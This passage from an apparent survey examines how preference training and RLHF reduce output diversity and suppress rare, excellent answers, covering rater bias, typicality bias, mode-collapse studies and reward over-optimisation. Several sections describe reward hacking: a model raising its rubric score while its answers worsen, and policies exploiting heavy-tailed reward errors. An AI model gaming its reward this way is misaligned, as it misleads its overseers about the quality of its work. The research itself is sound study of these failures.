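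Random error is still the least harmful kind, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. Best-of-N uses only that order, so with enough labels it would pick the same answer as it would without the error. Reinforcement learning can compensate for the smaller reward gaps between answers with a smaller β, although this increases the risk of over-optimisation. Noisy labels are also worth keeping, since Stiennon and colleagues found that omitting low-confidence labels made their reward models less accurate and that leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't help.

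### Systematic error does not average out

The reworded requests in PluriHarms show that only some rating errors cancel out in the average. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) because raters erred in both directions. For the two reactor requests, 24% gave very different scores, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A larger group of raters would make those two averages more precise but would not close the gap between them.

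*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could bias the reward model. In the paper's model, a rater's chance of preferring an answer depends on their state at the time, and the reward model learns from the average over all states. If states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects fade as labels accumulate. But if raters spend months under similar strain, and it pushes their choices in the same direction, its effect stays in the average. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

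The Anthropic project provides more direct evidence of a shared mistake. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and found that they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Suppose a plausible false link adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. An honest answer that deserves a lead of 0.4, or 60% of the choices, would then trail by 0.1 and win 48%. At β = 0.1, the false link alone would cause training to multiply the odds of the answer containing it by about 150. Lowering β to help rare answers would increase this advantage.

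### A minority's strong preference can disappear

Raters may also disagree because they like different things. Suppose 20% of raters value story D 10 points above story A, while 80% value it 1 point below. Story D's average value is higher by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But if every rater chooses the story they like better, story D loses 80 to 20, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 1.39 lower than story A's. At β = 0.1, ideal training would divide story D's odds against story A by about a million.

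No rater has made a mistake here, and adding more raters would only confirm the result. Whether story D should win is debatable, because averaging assumes that a point means the same for every reader. It might be better to write story D for those who love it and story A for everyone else. But a developer cannot learn from the votes alone that this choice exists, since the votes would look the same if the minority cared as little as the majority.

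If raters were a little inconsistent, their choices would preserve some of the lost information. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with these points as rewards. The minority would almost always choose story D, while the majority, who care less, would choose it 27% of the time. Story D would then win about 42% of its comparisons, so it would still lose overall, but by much less.

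Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Bai and colleagues collected this information but used it only to exclude the weakest preferences, and they counted every remaining comparison equally. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that almost everyone now reduces graded comparisons to one chosen and one rejected answer before training. Keeping the grades would help only partly, since one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

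With more than two answers, the reward depends on the whole set of comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model. It includes the rater's tastes, mood and reading of the instructions. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines these differences according to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every alternative they rank below it.

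The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model fits its rewards. If every pair appears equally often and the model can give each answer any score, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

for every answer a. Here σ is the logistic function, and b runs over all the answers, with a's comparison with itself counting as half a win. The right side is a's total share of wins, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward.

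This rule can overturn a majority's choice. The example might also include four mediocre stories. The 80% rank story A first, story D second and the mediocre stories below them. The 20% rank story D first and dislike story A so much that they put it last. Averaged over its five rivals, story A wins 80% of its comparisons and story D wins 84%. Story D therefore gets the higher reward, although it still loses to story A by 80 to 20. If the minority ranked story A second instead of last, its average would rise to 96% and it would easily get the higher reward. The result reflects some of the minority's strength of feeling, but only because the mediocre stories happened to be in the comparison set.

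Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most of the disagreements they studied to causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style. Ordinary reward modelling treats these disagreements as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues caution that some apparent differences in values come from different readings of the same instruction. Clearer instructions might resolve those but would not remove differences in taste.

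Raters in a single pool may have similar tastes. The InstructGPT researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But these raters came from the same suppliers and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about readers with unusual tastes. Where tastes differ, optimisation can exaggerate the majority's preference.

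### Are large differences in quality safe?

Raters agree more often when one answer is clearly better. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, so many disagreements may have come from details one person had missed, although discussion can also produce conformity. The average preference of a group was also somewhat stable over time. In most batches, raters compared human-written summaries with summaries from the same baseline model, and the proportion preferring each stayed roughly constant.

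Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their helpfulness data. Their reward model predicted choices more accurately when its scores were further apart, and accuracy rose closely in line with the Bradley-Terry formula. This is partly a result of how the reward model is trained, because it learns large gaps from choices that raters make reliably. Stiennon and colleagues' easy pairs are better evidence, because the researchers identified them by the source of the summaries.

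Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each of 512 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest reward gaps, and for more than half in the fifth with the largest. The test used a language model instead of people, and the reward model that measured the gaps had been trained on the same pairs. Lin and colleagues recommend training on pairs with large gaps, and report that this improves reward models. However, this could also remove the close comparisons from which a reward model might learn to tell a superb story from a good one.

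A clear gap in quality therefore helps story A beat the rambling story B more than it helps story D beat story A. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the hardest pairs to compare were two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning model. Raters see more pairs like these as training removes the obvious failures. A large gap also doesn't settle a difference of taste, since the 20% who preferred story D by 10 points were sure of their choice and were still outvoted.

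## Do raters mark down unfamiliar answers?

Most raters voted against story D because they liked something else better. It may also lose votes to typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, even among raters whose other tastes would favour it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this bias is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few similar answers although many good ones exist. In one of their examples, a model writes three stories about a bear, and in all three an old bear ambles through a forest along a path it has walked for fifteen or twenty years.

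### Why familiar text might win

The hypothesis that raters mark down unfamiliar answers comes from psychology. People come to like things they encounter often, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968 as the mere-exposure effect. Research on processing fluency suggests that text seems truer and better to readers when it is easy to take in. People also accept information less critically when it fits what they already expect.

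Story D takes more effort to read than story A, because the rater has to notice that a seal is telling the story and work out that the missing bear is asleep. Some readers would enjoy this, but a rater with many comparisons to get through might prefer story A.

Zhang and colleagues express the idea by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's merit, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and α is the weight of the typicality bias. The paper's equation also includes a noise term, which cancels when answers to the same request are compared because it is the same for all of them. The base model has learned to predict a vast range of text, so its probabilities roughly measure how conventional an answer is. Raters respond to merit alone if α is zero, but if it is positive, every tenfold fall in an answer's base probability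 lowers its reward by 2.3α.

### What do the ratings show?

To test for a positive α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. For each response, they calculated the average log probability per token under a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to test whether the more predictable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating.

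Raters tended to give more predictable responses higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α, which measures this tendency, was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In the fitted model, a response that is one standard deviation more predictable than the other response in its pair has about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

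Zhang and colleagues also checked four more datasets. The check was cruder because most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness. They took 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often each of five pretrained models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the other response. The share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. Sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the lowest figure could be luck, but the others probably are not. Only two of the datasets consist entirely of human judgements. GPT-4 made the judgements in another, and the fourth mixes sources.

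These results show that raters modestly favoured more predictable responses, though they often chose the less predictable one. Optimisation can turn this modest tendency into a large change in a model's output.

### How much better must an unfamiliar answer be?

Putting the two-part reward into the ideal solution for RLHF gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

A positive α raises the exponent on the base probability above 1. Suppose the four stories about the bear and the seal had equal merit, and α and β were both 0.1. The exponent would be 2, so training would square the base probabilities and rescale them to add to 1. Story A would rise from 60% to 79%, and story D would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,600. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker in such cases. They expect ties to be common in creative writing, where many answers can be equally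 good.

A better answer can overcome this disadvantage if its lead in merit is large enough. After ideal training, a rare answer is more common than a typical one only if

r_true(rare) − r_true(typical) > (α + β) · log(π₀(typical) / π₀(rare))

Without typicality bias, the factor on the right would be β alone. At β = 0.1, an answer that starts out 10,000 times less common than its rival would then need the 72% preference calculated earlier. With an illustrative α of 0.1, the factor doubles to 0.2, and the answer needs a lead of 0.2 × 9.2, or 1.84. That corresponds to a true preference of 86%, meaning the answer would win 86% of comparisons if raters ignored typicality.

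| Typicality bias α | True preference needed at β = 0.1 | True preference needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 87% |

Lowering β reduces the lead a rare answer needs to win, but the bias keeps that lead from falling below α times the logarithm. When α is 0.1, the minimum is 0.92, which means unbiased raters would have to prefer the rare answer 72% of the time. Without the bias, a small enough β would let the rare answer win with almost any real advantage.

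Training makes an answer that falls short of the minimum even rarer. If α and β are both 0.1 and unbiased raters would choose the rare answer 60% of the time, actual raters would choose it only 37% of the time, and ideal training would divide its odds relative to the typical answer by about 170. If unbiased raters would choose it 80% of the time, actual raters would choose it 61% of the time, and training would multiply its odds by about 100, but it would still be only about 1/95 as common as the typical answer.

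Story D needs less, because its base probability is only 60 times lower than story A's. With the rewards of 3 and 1 from the original example, an α of 0.1 lowers the β at which story D overtakes story A from about 0.49 to 0.39. An α of 0.49 or more would keep story D behind at every β.

The estimates from HelpSteer can't directly replace the illustrative α because they apply to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Suppose that a seal narrator is a 1-in-10,000 choice, but the rest of a 200-token story is as predictable as any other. The unusual choice lowers the story's total log probability by 9.2 but its average by only 0.046. With a weight of 0.57 on the total, the story would lose 5.2 points of reward, and raters would choose it over an equally good rival only 0.5% of the time. With the same weight on the average, as in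 HelpSteer, it would lose 0.03 points, and raters would choose it 49% of the time.

HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings also may not be on the same scale as the reward in a particular training run. And preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, unlike the pretrained models used to measure typicality. The regression therefore supports a positive α but doesn't show how strongly training would amplify it. It is also better evidence that raters dislike unusual prose than that they dislike unusual ideas, since an original premise told in plain sentences barely changes the average per token.

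### Is typical text simply better?

Two answers can have the same correctness rating even though one is well organised and the other is muddled. The clearer answer deserves its higher helpfulness rating, but its sentences are probably also easier for a language model to predict. The regression's estimate of bias would then include raters' justified preference for clearer answers.

A rater who distrusts unlikely text will be right much of the time, because such text is often bad. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked a model's candidates for the next token of a story by probability, down to about the 80,000th. The model then completed the text from different candidates, and another model judged whether the results made sense. Some candidates far down the ranking led to good continuations, but those around them led to nonsense.

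*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that generated text gets worse when it is very improbable or very probable, and that human writing isn't the most probable text. The two-part reward always rises with predictability, so the formula can at best describe the middle of the probability range.

Length could also account for part of the effect. The first words of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so a short answer tends to have a lower average log probability per token than a long one. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's work, a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising. They reduced this length effect by showing the model the request before the story. Zhang and colleagues also define typicality relative to the request, but their regression adjusts only for correctness, not length. If raters like longer answers, some of that preference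 could be mistaken for a preference for predictable ones.

The cleanest test would compare texts of equal quality that differ only in predictability, but such texts are hard to produce. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make a language model's stories less predictable without making them worse, but their methods ruined so many stories that no clean comparison met the quality standard they had set in advance.

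They also tested whether trained models prefer predictable stories. They followed two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and DPO, and asked each version which of two stories was better. If training had passed on a strong preference for predictable stories, the later versions should have chosen them more often. In the main estimates, none of the trained versions shifted toward predictable stories by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out a shift of 2.7 points on an average pair or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

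That result concerns small models acting as judges, so it is weak evidence about people. It still poses a problem for the strongest version of the typicality hypothesis, because preference training seems to pass on biases that raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests this with simulated raters who favour responses signed with certain groups of names, and with real raters' biases about length and formatting. In the simulated case, the model used each group of names equally often before preference training, so any imbalance afterwards had to come from the preferences. Every model trained with DPO learned the shared bias in every setting tested.

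People seem to favour predictable text among equally correct answers, but nobody has shown how much of this preference is unjustified. For story D, it may matter little whether the preference is justified. If raters use familiarity as a quick guide to quality, they will usually be right, because most strange stories are strange by mistake, but they will make their worst errors on the few that are excellent.

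### At which stage does variety disappear?

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that rater preferences may not be the main cause of mode collapse, because most of the loss of diversity occurred before the model was trained on them. They measured how much a model's poems differed in meaning at each stage of Tulu 3, a series of openly released models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. Its score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, the stage that trains on preferences. About 70% of the total loss happened before DPO, although DPO then removed nearly half of the remaining diversity.

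Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) write in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that early work, from 2023, found less variety in summaries after RLHF, both among answers to one request and across requests, but no meaningful difference in instruction following. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity differently.

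Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. A third line, RL-Zero, goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

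| Model line | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

All figures are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity. Nearly all of the Think line's diversity loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct line lost much more during DPO than the Think line did, but both ended at nearly the same level.

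Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the example answers. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, while the Instruct models used a wider range of sources. But the comparison isn't clean, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began with the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. Training on the broader examples typically restored about 40% of the lost diversity. The DPO figures are also an imperfect measure of human taste, since a GPT model made some of the choices in the Instruct line's preference data.

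Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similarly early change when they measured predictability rather than variety. They used OLMo-2's pretrained model to score stories from each stage of Zephyr's training. Compared with stories by Zephyr's own pretrained model, the stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. When they used a Zephyr ancestor to score OLMo-2's stories, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. DPO made the stories more predictable to the fully trained model of the same family but not to an outside model, so it seems to have strengthened a style particular to the model family without making the writing more conventional in general.

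Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer three opinion surveys in the role of people from particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real people's answers did. After fine-tuning on at least roughly 3,000 human answers, all four models' match rates were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning on human solutions reduced their variety toward the human level.

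A small amount of data could move a model further from the human rate. The model that started closest to that rate on the surveys moved to about twice the human rate or more on one of them before more examples brought it back. Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically that errors from limited data can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data. A model that closely matches the source of its examples must also have close to the same variety as that source.

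This makes imitation different from preference training. A model that imitates enough varied human examples should become as varied as they are. If the examples come from two other models, adding more will only teach the model the narrower range of those two. In preference training with a positive α, the target is narrower than the base model's output, so more comparisons from the same raters would bring the model closer to that narrow target.

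Raters may still be partly responsible for an early loss of variety. The Instruct line's examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had already been through preference training. Some of the raters' preference for familiar answers could have passed to the Instruct models through these examples, before DPO began.

### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

Ordinary measures of diversity don't distinguish between a model that stops writing story B, which rambles and has no value, and one that stops writing story D, its best work.

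On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, which let them separate a loss of diversity in correct answers from the removal of mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, 83% of the loss in diversity remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38% remained in one and less than 10% in the other, where most of the lost diversity had come from incorrect answers.

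No such check exists for fiction, where the trade-off was especially sharp. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, while the finished Think and Instruct models each produced about 2.6. The Think model used much more varied wording than the pretrained model, so it was telling similar stories in different words. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero, whose training included no reward for creative writing, kept nearly all of the original variety, and its stories beat the pretrained model's only about half the time.

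The finished models are clearly better for most users. But the 97% is an average over ordinary stories, and a pretrained model that wrote one masterpiece in every hundred stories could still lose 97% of its comparisons. Finding out whether training had removed those masterpieces would require comparing the best of many stories from each model.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Karouzos and colleagues report that preference-trained models score higher by this measure. Suppose a base model writes sixteen very different stories, of which only two are good, while a trained model writes sixteen good stories of three kinds. The trained model repeats itself more, but it gives the user a wider choice of good stories. Answering the question about story D requires a high threshold, however, because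 a model can offer a wide choice of competent stories and no masterpiece.

Unusual answers can also disappear from a model's normal output but remain obtainable with a different prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tulu model after DPO for several poems at once, each with its probability, it recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity.

Stronger training can weaken that ability too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions on which either answer was reasonable. With supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, the favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. As training continued, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to, mostly because they could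 no longer identify which answer matched the instruction.

This training was deliberately one-sided and dealt with cultural values, so the result may not carry over to fiction. If it does, asking for something strange might no longer be enough to get story D. In these experiments, further training on recognising which answer belonged to which side restored much of the lost ability to follow the instruction, while the model's usual preference stayed mostly the same.

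## Can a reward model tell an excellent answer from a good one?

Raters seldom see the best answers, so the reward model has the least data about them. If raters compare 100,000 random pairs of the base model's answers, about 2,000 pairs will include an answer from the best 1%, but only about 10 will contain two such answers. The reward model can learn that the best answers are better than ordinary ones, but it gets almost no direct evidence about how to rank the best answers among themselves.

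Indirect evidence is weak too. Raters might prefer a good story to an ordinary one 95% of the time and a superb story to an ordinary one 99% of the time, but telling those rates apart takes hundreds of comparisons. If 30% of labels are random, the rates become 81.5% and 84.3%, and telling them apart takes thousands.

### How can quality fall while the reward rises?

Over-optimisation is expensive to measure with people, because they would have to judge answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised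 a language model against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

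Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better than the average answer, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

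Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

This design treats the gold model as correct by definition. If the gold model had a typicality bias, its score would go up as stories became more conventional. The experiment therefore measures errors in learning the raters' choices but not errors in the choices themselves.

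*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat each answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

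σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average the best of n normal draws is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Even if p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M.

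The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but real reward models generalise. The experiments used real reward models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on new requests. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. The study used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than reinforcement learning, and it involved no human raters.

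### Why do mistakes at the top matter most?

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from that of *Verbalized Sampling*) traces over-optimisation to the reward model's errors in scoring the highest-quality answers. Its theorem defines an answer's true reward as its percentile when the base model's answers to the same request are ranked by true quality, so an answer with a reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of what the base model writes. Average true reward therefore equals the win rate against the base model.

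An imperfect reward model changes the order. The theorem represents it as a function f that turns an answer's true reward into a score, and assumes that the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ideal training multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score/β). Because the spread of scores is always the same, all such reward models move the language model equally far from the base model for a given β. What differs is the win rate:

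∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β · (exp(1/β) − 1)]

In this formula, u is a score and f⁻¹(u) is the true percentile of the answers that receive it. The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. At β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers gets 63% of the new probability, while the lower-scoring half gets less than 1%. A reward model that misranks good and excellent answers therefore does much more harm than one that misranks bad and very bad answers.

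The formula gives the following win rates for four reward models. The second ranks the best 10% of answers correctly and puts the other 90% in reverse order below them. The last two reverse the order only within the best 10% or the best half.

| β | KL divergence | All correct | Only best 10% correct | Best 10% reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 64% | 89% | 60% |
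| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95% | 84% | 92% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 97% | 92% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 51% |

A reward model that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly works nearly as well as one that ranks every answer correctly once the KL divergence reaches about 3. If it ranks the best half in reverse order, harder optimisation brings the trained model back to the base model's level.

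Reversing the best 10% does less damage to the win rate, which never drops far below its peak, but it nearly eliminates the excellent answers. Story D could disappear this way without any sign of trouble in the win rate. At β = 0.01, a correct ranking raises the share of outputs that match the base model's best 1% from 1% to 63%. The reversed ranking cuts that share to about 1 in 13,000, although the trained model still beats the base model 91% of the time.

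The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that training reaches the ideal solution and that two equally good answers always get the same score, whereas a real reward model may favour the longer one. It also assumes an even spread of scores, which rules out extreme errors. To rank the best 10% correctly, a reward model must also keep every worse answer out of the top tenth of scores, which is difficult when some of those answers are unlike anything in its training data.

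### Can a rubric separate strong answers?

A stronger model can supply the excellent answers that the base model rarely gives. Zhang and colleagues tried this on medical questions with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. They trained one reward model on pairs of the base model's answers and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model produced a 26.8% win rate against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the base model, compared with 22.4% for the second. Combining the two sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, about the same. The researchers suspect that the stronger model's answers taught the reward model to favor superficial features that impress a judge.

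They had more success with rubrics, written lists of weighted criteria. GPT-4.1 drafted a rubric for each request, and GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria an answer met. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers and added or rewrote criteria that would distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly identified a life-threatening blood clot and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion about urgent imaging that only one answer met. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

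| Rubric | Win rate, general requests | Win rate, health | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four pairs from many strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |

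Better and more varied examples improved results and delayed over-optimisation in longer training runs. The final column shows how often the rubric chose the same answer as GPT-4.1 when both answers were strong. The researchers counted ties as errors, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Accuracy on pairs of weaker answers was 66% to 70%, so even refined rubrics were much less accurate when both answers were strong.

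The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that disagreement between writer and judge would not obscure the effect of the examples. But this means the win rates show only that rubrics can convey GPT-4.1's preferences, and they are not direct evidence about human raters. The HealthBench score, which rose from 0.300 to 0.351, is more independent. The general requests also excluded creative writing, and the researchers cited a request for a good bedtime story as an example of one with many good answers.

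*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, found that a model can improve its rubric score while its answers get worse. Part of the problem was the model that checked answers against the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini checked answers to medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. A typical mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

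A better checker reduced these mistakes, but the rubrics also had gaps. On medical questions, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of requests when judging with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers for 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for criteria about what to avoid, including factual errors, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or dull.

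These figures show a correlation, and the judges were again models. Mahmoud and colleagues also used different rubrics and started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B-Base, by contrast, had a win rate of only 5.2% before training, so a rubric could help it a lot by fixing basic faults. For fiction, a rubric might easily include a check that the bear goes home. It would reward the waiting seal's narration only if someone had already seen a story like D and understood why it worked.

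### What if a few scores are wildly wrong?

The KL penalty may not stop a language model from occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality plus error. The outcome depends on how quickly the chance of an error above t shrinks as t grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

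For example, suppose the chance that a base-model answer has an error above t is 1/t³. A model could give an answer with an error above 1,000 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model. This would raise its average reward by about 10 or more at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Giving an answer with an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 times would raise it by at least as much at a divergence of 0.0024. In both cases, the model's average quality would be no better than the base model's. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), either strategy would require a divergence of about 10.

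The proof shows that such strategies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. Outputting the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

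The decline that Gao and colleagues observed could still occur with light tails if error and quality are not independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that they are not, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the extreme case, but not ordinary errors in ranking the best answers.

### Why can an accurate reward model teach slowly?

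A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be little use for reinforcement learning, because the size of the differences between scores also matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the model being trained currently gives. If these scores barely differ, training only weakly favours one answer over another. They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3.

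A reward model that rewards only masterpieces produces scores with low variance, which lengthens the minimum training time. If it gives 1 to one answer in 10,000 and 0 to the rest, the variance is about 0.0001. If it gave 1 to half the answers and 0 to the other half, the variance would be 0.25. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is about 14 times longer in the first case. Giving credit for partial merits would increase the variance, and it can also lead training to a rare answer in steps.

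Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They compressed the differences between these scores while keeping their order, which produced a reward model that was perfectly accurate but slow to train on. Less accurate reward models with more variance improved true quality faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, some worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, their errors caused true quality to level off or fall.

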